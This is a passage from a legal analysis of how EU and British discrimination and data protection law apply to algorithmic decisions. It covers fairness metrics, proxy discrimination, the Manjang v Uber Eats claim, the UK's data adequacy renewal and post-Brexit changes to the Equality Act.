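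The share form exposes a weakness in the case law. In many sex discrimination judgments, the CJEU has in effect asked only whether women made up most of the people who lost out. Wachter and colleagues call this test negative dominance. The women here would fail it because they are only 48% of those rejected, even though the tool rejects 70% of women and 50% of men. The results are worse for small minorities. Suppose a company with 100 white employees and 10 black ones harms all 10 black employees. It could avoid a finding of negative dominance by harming 10 white employees as well, whereas demographic parity would require it to harm all 100. An employer could also split a group of women by ethnicity until no subgroup was a majority of those harmed. Wachter and colleagues urge courts to drop the test, which arose in disputes where it did little damage because women were about half of the population.

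Wachter and colleagues propose reporting conditional demographic disparity as standard evidence, and they illustrate it with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, yet the statisticians who examined the figures found no department with a significant bias against women. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most people. In a published subset of the data, women made up 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. After weighting each department's figures by its number of applicants, Wachter and colleagues get 42% and 40%, a small advantage for women. For the screening tool, the same calculation gives women 40% of passes and 40% of rejections, which matches their share of the applicants.

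### Who decides that role is a fair comparison

The arithmetic shows that role accounts for the gap in the example, but not whether the law should let role excuse it. The employer and a rejected woman would each have arguments on that question.

The employer would argue that comparing office applicants with engineers is meaningless because they don't compete for the same jobs. The woman would answer that the employer applied one tool to everyone, and a Supreme Court decision would give her some support. Alongside *Essop*, the court decided the claim of Mr Naeem, a Muslim prison chaplain. Chaplains' pay rose with length of service, and the Prison Service had employed Muslim chaplains on salaries only since 2002, so on average they earned less than Christian chaplains. The employment appeal tribunal had compared only the chaplains appointed since 2002, among whom there was no gap. The Supreme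 Court rejected that approach and held that the comparison should include all the workers whom the rule affects. Mr Naeem still lost, because the Prison Service had justified the pay scale.

On that reasoning, a tribunal would probably compare all 1,000 applicants, find a particular disadvantage, and consider role when deciding whether the rule was justified. The employer would then have the burden of proof. But if the tool used a separate model or pass mark for each role, a tribunal might see two rules, each with its own pool of applicants and no gap in either pool. The outcome could therefore depend on how the judge describes the rule, even if the results were the same.

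Evidence outside the data would also matter. The employer may have shown its engineering adverts mainly to men, its recruiters may have steered women towards the office jobs, or it may have no good reason for passing only 20% of administrative applicants. A developer that can freely choose the conditions for the comparison can also usually find one that shrinks a gap. For example, comparing only applicants with unbroken careers would hide much of the effect of a tool that penalises time spent raising children.

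Wachter and colleagues think that EU law does not lend itself to a single automated test, because judges decide case by case how far a rule reaches, which group it disadvantages, whom to compare that group with, how serious the harm is, and what evidence counts. National laws seldom set a threshold. They regard this flexibility as deliberate, and they fear that developers who write one fairness measure into their software will take over choices that belong to courts. So their own measure shows the size of a gap between groups but does not determine whether it is unlawful. They also warn against searching every possible subgroup for a gap, because in a large enough search some will appear by chance.

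Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* by examining the assumptions behind each measure. Using demographic parity implies that past records should not decide who deserves a benefit. Equalised odds requires a model to make mistakes at the same rate for each group, judged against the records of who was suitable, so using it means accepting those records. Suppose the records rate 50% of the men and 30% of the women in the example as suitable. A model that reproduced those ratings perfectly would make no mistakes, so it would satisfy equalised odds while still passing 50% of the men and 30% of the women. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, a follow-up by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, calls such measures "bias preserving" and argues that the purpose of EU law is to reduce existing inequality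 as well as to prevent new discrimination.

The judges have not been consistent either. Weerts and colleagues discuss *YS v NK*, a dispute about a cut to large Austrian pensions. The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, thought the cut fell mainly on men only because men had earned more to begin with, and so needed less justification. A comparison of pass rates would have shown a disparity, but the Advocate General thought the disparity did not deepen existing inequality. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues trained models to meet demographic parity on three standard datasets, covering reoffending, income and law students, and checked the results with conditional demographic disparity. The effect of the correction varied between datasets. They conclude that a model's legal fairness depends on the case and the justification offered, although none of their datasets came from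 an actual lawsuit.

Sargeant and Magnusson object to parity measures for a different reason. They argue that British law accepts that people differ in risk or ability, so a gap between groups may reflect a true difference. In their view, a developer can be blamed only for error. They propose "conditional estimation parity", which compares how far a model's estimates are from the true probabilities for each group. The measure is attractive where a bank's model underrates women who would have repaid. Its weakness is that nobody knows the true probabilities, especially for people the bank has always turned away.

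### American thresholds and unlawful repairs

Some companies that sell hiring software adopted an American answer to such questions without waiting for courts to settle them. Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2019), in *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, examined three products used in the UK that claimed to reduce bias. Pymetrics, from the United States, had candidates play games and compared their results with those of the hiring company's best performers. HireVue, also American, scored video interviews and tried to reduce bias partly by removing indicators that harmed a protected group. The British product, Applied, left the scoring to people and helped them find and reduce bias. The study drew on patents, marketing material and, in one case, source code, but had no access to any trained model. It therefore covers how the companies defined bias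 and cannot show how fairly the products treated candidates.

Both American companies took their definition from US employment guidelines. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection method raises concern if any group's pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Pymetrics built this check into free software called audit-AI. The screening tool in the example would fail overall, since 30% is 60% of 50%, but pass easily within each role.

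Neither British nor EU law has a four-fifths rule, and passing that test offers little safety. *Seymour-Smith*, a British case that the House of Lords referred to the CJEU in the 1990s, illustrates this. Employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal, and 77.4% of men met the condition against 68.9% of women. The women's rate was 89% of the men's, so an employer who relied on audit-AI would have expected no case to answer. The CJEU thought the figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference. In 2000, a majority of the Law Lords held that a gap of that order was considerable because it had persisted for years, but they accepted the government's justification.

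Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues worried that British employers who used American hiring software were also adopting American ideas of fairness without being told. They also noted that European candidates have a right under data protection law to find out how their data is processed. American candidates generally lack this right, and US vendors might not have designed their software to accommodate it.

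Closing a gap in pass rates can be unlawful. To equalise the rates in the example while passing 420 people, the employer would pass 42% of each sex, which means 252 men instead of 300 and 168 women instead of 120. The easiest way is to lower the pass mark for women, but that treats applicants differently by sex, and the 48 men who lose their places could claim direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues compare such adjustments to hiring quotas, which the CJEU allows only if they are flexible. British law is at least as strict. Section 159 of the Equality Act lets an employer prefer a candidate from an under-represented group only over someone equally qualified, and not as a standing policy. The employer could instead fail more men until both rates were 30%, but the CJEU has repeatedly held that the remedy for unequal treatment is to give the disadvantaged group what the others have. It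 is safer to remove the cause of the gap, for instance by dropping a question that does not predict performance, because the same rule then applies to everyone.

### When a proxy amounts to direct discrimination

Most of this literature assumes that algorithms discriminate indirectly, and Wachter and colleagues expected direct cases to be rare. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argued that this assumption was wrong in law and undesirable in principle, and that some common kinds of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination. The distinction matters because an employer can rarely justify direct discrimination.

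They blame the assumption partly on American law, where the nearest equivalent to direct discrimination usually requires intent or an explicit classification. European and British law require neither. In the Dutch case *Dekker* (1990), the CJEU held that an employer discriminates directly if it treats a woman worse because she is pregnant, even if it would hire other women. So removing sex from a model's data does not always rule out a claim of direct discrimination, because the model may rely on a complete proxy for sex.

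It is hard to decide how closely a proxy must be linked to a protected characteristic. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth, Binns and Adams-Prassl, 2024) distinguishes proxy capacity from proxy use. A variable, or a combination of variables, has proxy capacity if it is inextricably linked to the characteristic. Proxy use means that the model relies on it and that this significantly influences the result. A photograph may reveal skin colour, for example, without the model using it for that. Two variables that are not proxies on their own may also form one together. If a school admitted only boys until a certain year, attendance alone is weak evidence of sex, but attendance plus an age above a certain limit identifies only men.

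To see whether developers could spot proxies, researchers analysed a standard dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They used mutual information, which is 0 when one variable reveals nothing about another and 1 when it reveals everything. The variable for a person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.271 against sex, which a hurried developer might ignore. Yet almost all the people recorded as "husband" were male, and almost all those recorded as "wife" were female. The score averages over all the variable's values, so it hid how closely these two matched sex. The researchers advise developers to inspect each value separately and to ask for a causal explanation, because some correlations are coincidental. For example, everyone in the data born in Laos had the same recorded race, but there were only 23 of them, and the CJEU held in *Jyske Finans* that country of birth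 does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

British judges define direct discrimination more narrowly than EU judges do. The leading British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), about a swimming pool that let people of state pension age in free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James, who was 61, paid and his wife did not. The House of Lords found direct sex discrimination. British judges have since required an "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic, though not everyone with the characteristic must be disadvantaged. The CJEU has been less strict. In *WABE* (July 2021), which joined two German cases, it held that banning all visible signs of belief at work was not direct discrimination, but that banning only large, conspicuous ones could be, because some religions require a head covering. Such a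 ban would also catch someone wearing a large political badge, so it would not be direct discrimination under the British test.

Amazon's experimental recruitment model shows what the difference could mean. The model, which the company says it never used to choose recruits, marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess team or an all-women's college. Weerts and colleagues doubt that attendance at an all-women's college can count as a neutral criterion, and it might well pass the exact test before a British tribunal. A direct discrimination claim based on the chess team would be harder because a man who had coached it would also lose marks. On a strict reading, that defeats the claim in Britain, but the CJEU might disregard that possibility.

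A broader version of the argument finds direct discrimination wherever the person would have done better but for the characteristic, however loose the correlation. Face recognition, for example, fails some people because of their skin colour even if race was never an input. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes this as the reading that Adams-Prassl and colleagues favour, and contrasts it with the tight connection that British judges have generally required. The paper concerns systems that put a yellow flag on uncertain predictions, which may affect minorities more often. It concludes that uncertainty is too remote from race to support a direct claim, and that indirect discrimination is the stronger claim. British judges have also refused to treat every cause of a decision as a reason for it. In *B v A*, a manager dismissed a woman after their relationship ended, and the tribunal attributed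 the dismissal to the break-up, although the relationship would presumably not have happened had she been a man. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth have shown that a direct claim is possible where a model relies on a near-perfect proxy. For looser correlations, a British claimant would be wise to plead indirect discrimination too.

### Manjang v Uber Eats

The best-known British claim of algorithmic bias at work came from Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who had delivered for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire since November 2019. To get work, couriers had to take a selfie in the app, which software compared with their account photo. Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* describes the check as a safety measure connected with Uber's licensing requirements. Manjang had repeated trouble with it, and in 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform, saying it had found "continued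 mismatches" in his photos, according to his solicitors, Bates Wells.

The Uber Eats driver went to an employment tribunal in October 2021, alleging indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the Equality Act in Great Britain, and the App Drivers and Couriers Union helped fund his case. The commission was concerned that a company could use AI to shut a worker out permanently and take away his income. The union regarded the number of selfies demanded of him as racial harassment, as BBC News reported in *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

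Uber Eats tried to have the claim thrown out before trial. The judge refused in 2022 and largely confirmed the decision in September 2023, according to Moss (2024), in *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*. Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles drivers biometric ID verification discrimination case* reports that Manjang applied three times to amend his case as the company disclosed more about the check. It also reports that Uber said people were involved in the checks, while Manjang said none had been involved in his. In March 2024 EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* announced a settlement. Neither side disclosed the sum, and Uber did not accept fault, according to Sumability's *Uber Pays Settlement to Courier After Facial Recognition Error*. By then Manjang had his account back and still worked for Uber Eats.

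The case settled, so the tribunal never decided whether the software worked worse for black couriers. Had it gone on, the requirement to pass the check would have been the provision, criterion or practice. Under *Essop*, Manjang would not have had to explain why the software failed, but he would still have needed evidence that the check disadvantaged black couriers as a group. The best-known study, *Gender Shades* (2018), found that commercial systems failed most often on darker-skinned women, but it tested software that guesses a person's sex, not software that matches two photographs. Only Uber had figures for its own check. Manjang spent two and a half years in preliminary disputes with the support of a regulator and a union, and few couriers would get that far alone.

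In 2022 a student complained that the face detection in her university's exam software often failed to recognise her, apparently because of her dark skin. According to Weerts and colleagues, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in an interim decision that her experience, together with research on face recognition, was enough to presume indirect discrimination, so the university had to prove otherwise. In its final decision in 2023 the Institute accepted the university's evidence that the software had not disadvantaged her.

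### Whether EU membership mattered

Manjang's claim did not depend on EU membership, because he brought it under the Equality Act. EU law had ceased to apply in Great Britain ten months earlier, but the Act's definition of indirect discrimination and its rule on the burden of proof had not changed. Data protection law would not obviously have helped him more in an EU state, since the rule on automated decisions then had the same wording in the EU and the UK. British judges had already considered face recognition in 2020, when the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its cameras, partly under the public sector equality duty.

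*Essop* does not depend on EU membership either, because it is a UK Supreme Court ruling on a British statute. It binds lower courts whatever the CJEU decides. Weerts and colleagues also use British judgments to explain the CJEU's. They say that British judges reason in more detail and that the two regimes developed over decades to mirror one another.

British employment judges can no longer ask the CJEU what counts as a "particular disadvantage" when software fails one group more often, though Dutch and Italian judges still can. This has made little difference to British claimants so far, because no judge in a member state has yet sent the CJEU a case that settles how the discrimination directives apply to a machine-learning model.

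British courts may already have missed a development on proxies, because the CJEU decided *WABE* six and a half months too late to bind them. If a model rejects an applicant for a trait that nearly always goes with her religion, she therefore has a better chance of proving direct discrimination in Germany than in England, although the wording of the law has hardly changed in either country.

Claimants are better placed in Britain than in the EU when a model uses nationality. For years the Dutch tax authority used a model that counted the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor for fraud in childcare benefits, and the government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021. Nationality is not a ground in the directives, so the Dutch data protection authority relied on the GDPR's fairness principle and Article 21 of the Charter. Weerts and colleagues note that it analysed the model as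 indirect discrimination. A parent in Britain could not rely on the Charter, but the Equality Act treats nationality as part of race, so the same model would be direct discrimination there unless other legislation authorised its use.

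## 2021 to 2026: UK data reform and the EU's adequacy decisions

The EU decides whether personal data may flow to the UK without extra formalities, and it can withdraw that permission. Any British government that wants to loosen its data rules, including those for AI, therefore has to consider how the EU would respond. It does not face this constraint when changing discrimination law in Great Britain, which does not require EU approval.

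A London bank that uses one credit model for customers in Leeds and Dublin may want its Irish subsidiary to send it repayment records to train the model. The EU GDPR lets personal data leave the EU only if it stays protected. The subsidiary could sign the European Commission's standard contract clauses, but it would then have to check whether British law undermined them. An adequacy decision spares it this work because the Commission has already found that the UK protects personal data well enough. In 2020 researchers at the New Economics Foundation and University College London estimated that the lack of an adequacy decision would cost British companies £1 billion to £1.6 billion.

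### How an adequacy decision works

The legal test for adequacy comes from a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States. The Commission had approved such transfers in 2000 under a scheme called Safe Harbour. In *Schrems I* (2015), the CJEU declared that approval invalid and held that a foreign country must offer protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. In *Schrems II* (2020), it struck down the replacement scheme, Privacy Shield, because American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy.

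According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025), which renewed the UK's adequacy, a country can offer "essentially equivalent" protection by different means from the EU's, as long as they work in practice. The Commission has to consider the country's respect for the rule of law and human rights, its data protection rules and case law, and the access its police and intelligence services have to personal data. It must also consider the remedies people can use, the independence of the regulator and the country's treaty commitments. Because the Commission judges the system as a whole, one weak rule does not necessarily prevent an adequacy decision.

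The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the EU's national regulators sit, gives an opinion on each draft adequacy decision. Representatives of the member states then vote on the draft before the Commission adopts it, as the EDPB's *Draft UK adequacy decisions* (2025) explains. The Commission must take account of the Board's opinion but need not follow it.

Once an adequacy decision is in force, national regulators cannot block transfers merely because they disagree with it. The Commission must review the decision at least every four years. The UK's decision also has an expiry date, which the Commission has imposed on no other country, according to the EDPB's *Opinion 26/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025).

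If protection in the UK falls short before then, the Commission must ask the British authorities to fix the problem, normally within three months. If they do not, it can start the procedure to suspend, repeal or narrow the decision, and in an emergency it can act at once. A court challenge usually starts as Schrems's did, with a complaint to a national regulator. If the regulator shares the complainant's doubts, national law must allow the regulator to go to court. That court can refer the question to the CJEU, the only court that can declare the decision invalid.

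### From the 2021 decisions to the 2025 Act

The Commission adopted two adequacy decisions on the UK on 28 June 2021, two days before the temporary arrangement in the trade agreement ran out. One covers transfers under the GDPR and the other data that police and prosecutors exchange. Because the UK had said it would write its own rules, the Commission set both to expire after four years, on 27 June 2025.

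It also left out data transferred for immigration control. The Data Protection Act 2018 allowed officials to restrict people's data rights where these would interfere with immigration control, but a month before the adequacy decision the Court of Appeal found that this exemption lacked the safeguards the UK GDPR required. Ministers amended the exemption in 2022, lost in the same court again in December 2023 and amended it once more in 2024. The Commission included immigration data only after that, in the 2025 renewal.

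In June 2021 a taskforce of three Conservative MPs recommended abolishing Article 22, which restricts automated decisions. That September the government consulted on the idea in *Data: a new direction*. Most respondents opposed it, and in 2022 the government decided to rewrite the article instead.

The rewritten article was part of the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill of July 2022, which the government replaced with a second version in March 2023. Campaigners objected to much of the bill, and People vs Big Tech's *Open Letter to the EU Commission regarding UK's data bill* warned that it would make the UK a "leaky valve" for Europeans' data. One clause would have required the ICO to consider the government's views when using its powers. The second bill had passed the Commons and was in the Lords when Rishi Sunak called an election in May 2024, and it fell when the parliamentary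 session ended.

Labour won the election and introduced its own Data (Use and Access) Bill in October 2024. It kept the looser approach to automated decisions but dropped the clause on the ICO, and the EDPB welcomed the omission. The bill became law on 19 June 2025, eight days before the adequacy decisions were due to expire. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1226* (2025) and a parallel decision on police data, both adopted on 24 June, extended that deadline to 27 December so that the Commission could assess the finished law.

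On 3 June 2025, while the bill was still before Parliament, seven civil society organisations wrote to Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, asking him to withdraw the UK's adequacy altogether, Computer Weekly reported. In the annex to their letter, which EDRi (2025) published, they complained that the bill weakened the right not to be subject to automated decisions for most kinds of personal data. The Commission nevertheless published a draft renewal on 22 July, and the Board adopted its opinion in October. The Commission renewed both decisions on 19 December, eight days before they were due to expire. They now run for six years, to 27 December 2031, with a review after four, according to the European Commission's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025).

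According to a commentary from the UEA Law School, the renewal reflects a judgment that continuity and trust matter more than short-term divergence. The timing supports this interpretation, because each time a refusal would have left thousands of companies with only a few days to find another legal basis for their transfers.

### What the Commission accepted

The 2025 Act allows most automated decisions if organisations offer safeguards, and keeps a general ban only on decisions that use special category data. The EDPB called this an untested departure from the previous framework and asked the Commission to examine its practical effects more closely.

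The Commission accepted the change for two reasons. People in the UK can still obtain human intervention in any significant decision that is fully automated. The Commission also thought the new rules were unlikely to affect data from the EU, because a company in the EU would typically make any decision about the people concerned and would have to follow the EU GDPR. It had used this second argument in its adequacy decisions on Japan and South Korea.

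The argument is sound for most Europeans. The EU GDPR still protects the bank's Dublin customers even if the model runs in London. There are some gaps, for example where an Irish company sends staff records to a British parent that decides on promotions by itself. But if the EU is concerned only with decisions about people whose data comes from the EU, it has little reason to object to how British lenders treat applicants in Leeds. Japan's data protection law had no general rule on automated decisions when the Commission approved it in 2019, so adequacy might well have survived even if Parliament had abolished Article 22 outright.

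The Board was also concerned about ministers' powers under the 2025 Act to change parts of the UK GDPR by regulations, which Parliament can accept or reject but not amend. The Commission thought the limits on these powers were sufficient. The campaign organisation Open Rights Group disagreed, and *Analysis of the Draft UK Adequacy Decision* (delli Santi, 2025) sets out its objections.

| What ministers may do by regulation | Limits the Commission relied on | Objection |
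|---|---|---|
| Define what counts as meaningful human involvement in a decision, or as a significant effect | Ministers must consult the ICO, both Houses must approve, and the article on safeguards stays as it is | EDPB: the scope of the power is unclear |
| Add "recognised legitimate interests", for which an organisation need not weigh its own interest against the individual's | Only for listed public interest objectives, and with the approval of both Houses | delli Santi: the objectives include the UK's important economic and financial interests |
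| Add new special categories of data and set conditions for using them | Ministers cannot remove or alter the existing categories | delli Santi: they could list party membership as a new category and then exempt it from protection |
| Approve transfers to other countries | Protection there must not be "materially lower" than in the UK | EDPB: the new test no longer mentions government access to data or the need for an independent regulator |

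The Commission has the better argument on special categories. A court is unlikely to let ministers shrink an existing protected category by using a power to add new ones. On recognised legitimate interests, delli Santi has a stronger case. The list already covers detecting and preventing crime, so a private company that scores customers for fraud may be able to skip the balancing exercise. It would still have to comply with the fairness principle and show that the scoring was necessary. A fraud model that discriminated unlawfully would therefore remain unlawful, but customers would have one fewer argument against being scored at all.

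Since the end of 2023, references to fundamental rights in the UK GDPR have covered only the ECHR rights in the Human Rights Act, and no longer the rights in EU law. David Erdos, a data protection scholar at Cambridge whom delli Santi quotes, says the phrase can no longer include "free-standing rights to such desiderata as privacy and non-discrimination". On his analysis, an employer that has to assess the risks of a recruitment model to applicants' "rights and freedoms" would often treat equal treatment only as one of their interests and give it less weight. The Commission replied that the remaining rights include the ECHR's own article on discrimination, although that article applies only to matters within the scope of another Convention right.

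The end of EU law's priority also matters more than the Commission acknowledged. The Court of Appeal was able to rule against the immigration exemption because the UK GDPR then prevailed over the Data Protection Act 2018. Under the 2025 Act, data protection law normally prevails over other new legislation, but the EDPB noted that certain exemptions in the 2018 Act now take precedence over the UK GDPR. Lawyers still dispute the effects of this change. Delli Santi concludes that courts can no longer correct the other exemptions, none of which has adequate safeguards like those judges required for the immigration exemption. One of them lets organisations withhold personal data where disclosing it would make crime harder to detect, which could leave someone with a high fraud score unable to find out why.

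The Commission met some of the Board's requests. It promised special attention to any new ministerial regulations, to transfers from the UK to other countries and to how the regulator handles complaints. It was less responsive about the regulator's new duty to consider innovation and competition. The draft had compared this duty to passages in the EU GDPR about balancing data protection with other aims. The Board replied that those passages do not set a list of objectives for regulators to pursue, and asked the Commission to reword the comparison. The Commission changed the wording in the final version, but a footnote still cites the same passages.

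The European Commission recorded that the ICO had issued 12 fines and 120 reprimands since 2021, while receiving about 40,000 complaints a year. It counted the ICO's guidance on fairness in AI among the regulator's achievements, although the guidance was already under review.

### Compensation for modest distress

Courts can also make the two systems diverge or converge again, as the law on compensation shows. Article 82 of both the EU GDPR and the UK GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage, including non-material damage such as distress, but neither text specifies how serious the distress must be.

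In May 2023, the CJEU ruled in a case against the Austrian postal service, which had used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to favour. A man sued because he was offended that the company had linked him to one of them. The court held that a breach of the GDPR does not entitle anyone to compensation unless they show damage, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a certain level of seriousness.

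In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a campaigner tried to sue Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users for secretly tracking them in the Safari browser. The UK Supreme Court blocked the claim because the Data Protection Act 1998 did not compensate people merely for losing control of their data.

The question of whether harm must be serious to justify compensation came back in a dispute over pension statements. In 2019 the pension administrator Paymaster, which trades as Equiniti, posted the annual statements of hundreds of Sussex police officers to out-of-date addresses. The statements included dates of birth, national insurance numbers and salaries. The UK Supreme Court's *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* records that only 14 of the 432 claimants had an arguable case that somebody had opened the envelope and read the contents. The High Court struck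 out the other claims. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal revived them and held that there was no threshold of seriousness. Legal Futures' *The future of data protection claims after Farley* explains that a claimant could seek compensation for fear of misuse if the fear was well founded.

The Austrian ruling came after the end of 2020, so it did not bind the Court of Appeal. The judges chose to agree with it, and Bird & Bird's *A Potential New Chapter in Data Privacy Litigation* describes the result as harmonising the UK's approach.

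Paymaster appealed, and the Supreme Court heard the case on 7 and 8 October 2026, with the Information Commissioner and Open Rights Group intervening. The court's page for the case lists no judgment. If the court restores a threshold for compensation, claimants in Ireland will be able to recover for distress that claimants in England cannot, even though Parliament will not have changed the wording of Article 82.

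The outcome will matter to people whom AI systems treat unfairly. Someone rejected by a biased recruitment model can rarely prove that she would otherwise have got the job, so distress may be the only damage she can show. Individual awards would be small, but a company that scores thousands of people could face a large bill if they sued together.

### The 2026 call for evidence

The government was considering further changes within seven months of the renewal. On 15 July 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a call for evidence under the title *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies*, which closed on 9 September. The department asked whether it should respond to AI with more guidance, targeted changes or "more fundamental reform".

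Several questions concern the rules that protect people from unfair AI. The department asked whether the principles of fairness and accuracy suit data-intensive technologies and will continue to do so. It also asked how organisations handle special category data, how they judge whether a decision is significant, and how much human reviewers affect outcomes. After an earlier consultation, the department believed that legal uncertainty may discourage companies from adopting AI. But it also invited people to describe their experience of contesting automated decisions, and stressed that effective protection builds public trust, so its questions could lead to tighter rules in places.

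On the same day, the department opened a separate inquiry into international transfers. It asked, among other things, whether the UK should grant "partial" adequacy to countries that could not meet the full standard, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT consults on data transfers, AI and re-use of public sector data*. Partial adequacy could trouble the Commission more than a change to the fairness principle, because EU data might then pass through the UK to countries the EU has not approved.

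Keir Starmer's government launched these inquiries, and Andy Burnham has since replaced him as prime minister. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* says it is unclear whether the new government will take the AI work further. If the government legislates, the changes could take effect around the time of the Commission's review, due at the end of 2029.

### How strong a brake adequacy is

Adequacy has probably limited how far British governments have departed from EU data protection law, though its effect is hard to separate from other influences. Ministers kept a version of Article 22 after most consultation respondents had opposed its removal. The clause on the ICO was dropped after a change of government. The immigration exemption is the clearest case of adequacy's influence, since the Commission withheld part of the UK's adequacy until ministers had fixed the exemption. Even there, British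 judges had ordered the changes.

The Commission has been lenient. It accepted everything it assessed in the 2025 Act, and the expiry date put pressure on both sides, since European companies also depend on the flow of data. Every adequacy decision struck down so far, including both American schemes, was struck down by the CJEU, in Safe Harbour's case after fifteen years. Open Rights Group's *UK Privacy Erosion Sparks EU Civil Society Call to Review Data Deal* reports a warning from campaigners that the UK's could be struck down too. The most likely grounds would be surveillance and transfers to other countries, because those affect data from the EU directly.

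The risk of losing adequacy therefore does little to stop the UK from weakening protections for AI fairness. Ending the ICO's independence would put adequacy at serious risk, but making it easier for British companies to reject British applicants by algorithm probably would not, provided that the government kept some safeguards.

Adequacy does not directly cover equality law. The Commission assesses whether the UK protects personal data, and it considers discrimination by employers or lenders only indirectly, through the fairness principle and the general requirement to respect human rights. If Parliament abolished indirect discrimination claims in Great Britain, the Irish subsidiary could still send its customers' records to London. The EU would have to rely instead on the trade agreement's weak labour clause.

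## 2023 to 2026: equality law changes in Great Britain and in the EU

Several protections in Great Britain's equality law would have lapsed at the end of 2023, when an Act cut most of the remaining connections between British statutes and EU law. Ministers amended the Equality Act in the last weeks of that year to preserve them, and people can still bring indirect discrimination claims. Since then, the Supreme Court has ruled on the meaning of sex in the Equality Act, and the EU has adopted new directives that the UK need not follow.

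### What Parliament ended in 2023

Eccles and Chen recall in *The quiet expiry of Brexit’s delegated powers* that the original bill would have revoked nearly all retained EU law unless ministers chose to keep it. This would have applied to the UK GDPR but not to the Equality Act, because the clause did not cover Acts of Parliament. The government dropped this plan before the bill became law in June 2023.

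The *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023* kept the inherited texts but removed the EU rules for interpreting them. Section 3 ended the priority of EU law over older British statutes and the courts' duty to interpret those statutes to fit EU law where possible. Section 4 removed the general principles of EU law, which are unwritten rules such as equal treatment, from domestic law. In 2010 the CJEU had relied on equal treatment when it told a German court to ignore a law under which years worked before the age of 25 did not count towards an employee's notice period. Section 2 ended the rights that people had directly under EU treaties and directives, such as the right to equal pay in Article 157.

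Older CJEU judgments generally still bind employment tribunals and the High Court. But the Department for Business and Trade's *Assimilated Law Parliamentary Report* (2026) explains that courts no longer generally interpret the inherited law according to EU principles, which is hard to reconcile with following those judgments. The law firm Lewis Silkin noted an argument that even tribunals should stop relying on a CJEU judgment if they could reach its result only by stretching the wording of a British statute. A tribunal can still follow a judgment if the wording of the Equality Act leaves room for it, but if the two conflict, the wording probably prevails. This put several equality rights at risk, because British claimants had relied on CJEU judgments that the Act did not reflect.

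### A power that ministers shelved

Section 6 of the 2023 Act would make it easier for senior judges to depart from older CJEU judgments, but it is not in force. Under the existing test, the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal do so very sparingly, according to Connie Cliff of the law firm Gowling WLG.

The official notes to the *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023* set out the replacement test. Judges would have to consider the fact that foreign court decisions do not usually bind them, any relevant changes in circumstances, and how far the CJEU's judgment restricts the proper development of British law. The government took some of these factors from a 2021 copyright case in which the Court of Appeal ultimately followed the CJEU.

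Section 6 would also let a tribunal refer a point of general public importance to a higher court without waiting for an appeal. The Attorney General could refer a point within six months of a case ending, even if neither party had appealed. The higher court's answer would not change the result for the parties, but it would bind tribunals afterwards.

*Danfoss*, a 1989 judgment in a Danish equal pay case, could be vulnerable. The CJEU held that if a pay system wholly lacks transparency and women earn less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. This greatly helps anyone challenging software that sets pay, since few employees can see how it works. With section 6 in force, a government that disliked *Danfoss* could ask the Court of Appeal to depart from it as soon as a tribunal had applied it.

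In May 2024 Conservative ministers set a start date of 1 October 2024 for section 6 in the *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 (Commencement No. 2)* (2024) regulations. Labour won the election in July and revoked them in September. According to Cliff, the business department told the Bar Council it would return to the subject as part of its work to "reset" relations with the EU. Ministers can still set a new date but have not done so.

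### The 2023 regulations

The 2023 Act also let ministers write the effects of EU law into British legislation before those effects lapsed. They used that power to make *The Equality Act 2010 (Amendment) Regulations 2023*, which took effect in Great Britain on 1 January 2024. The Cabinet Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Equality Act 2010 (Amendment) Regulations 2023* (2023) describes the regulations as keeping the law the same. Lewis Silkin, advising employers, thought some changes would look like new law in practice, because British appeal courts had not applied the CJEU judgments behind them.

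| Change to the Equality Act | EU case it preserves | Practical effect expected by Lewis Silkin |
|---|---|---|
| People outside a disadvantaged group can claim indirect discrimination (section 19A) | *CHEZ* (2015) | Perhaps the most material change |
| Employers must not make discriminatory public statements about recruitment (section 60A) | *NH* (2020) | Widens the law |
| Women can compare their pay with that of men at another employer if one body sets both sets of terms (section 79) | *Lawrence* (2002), on Article 157 | Little, as British courts already allowed it |
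| Disability at work includes difficulty in taking part in working life (Schedule 1) | *HK Danmark* (2013) | Little, as appeal tribunals already read it this way |
| Worse treatment of breastfeeding women at work is direct sex discrimination (section 13) | *Otero Ramos* (2017) | Arguably broadens the law, with little effect on employers |
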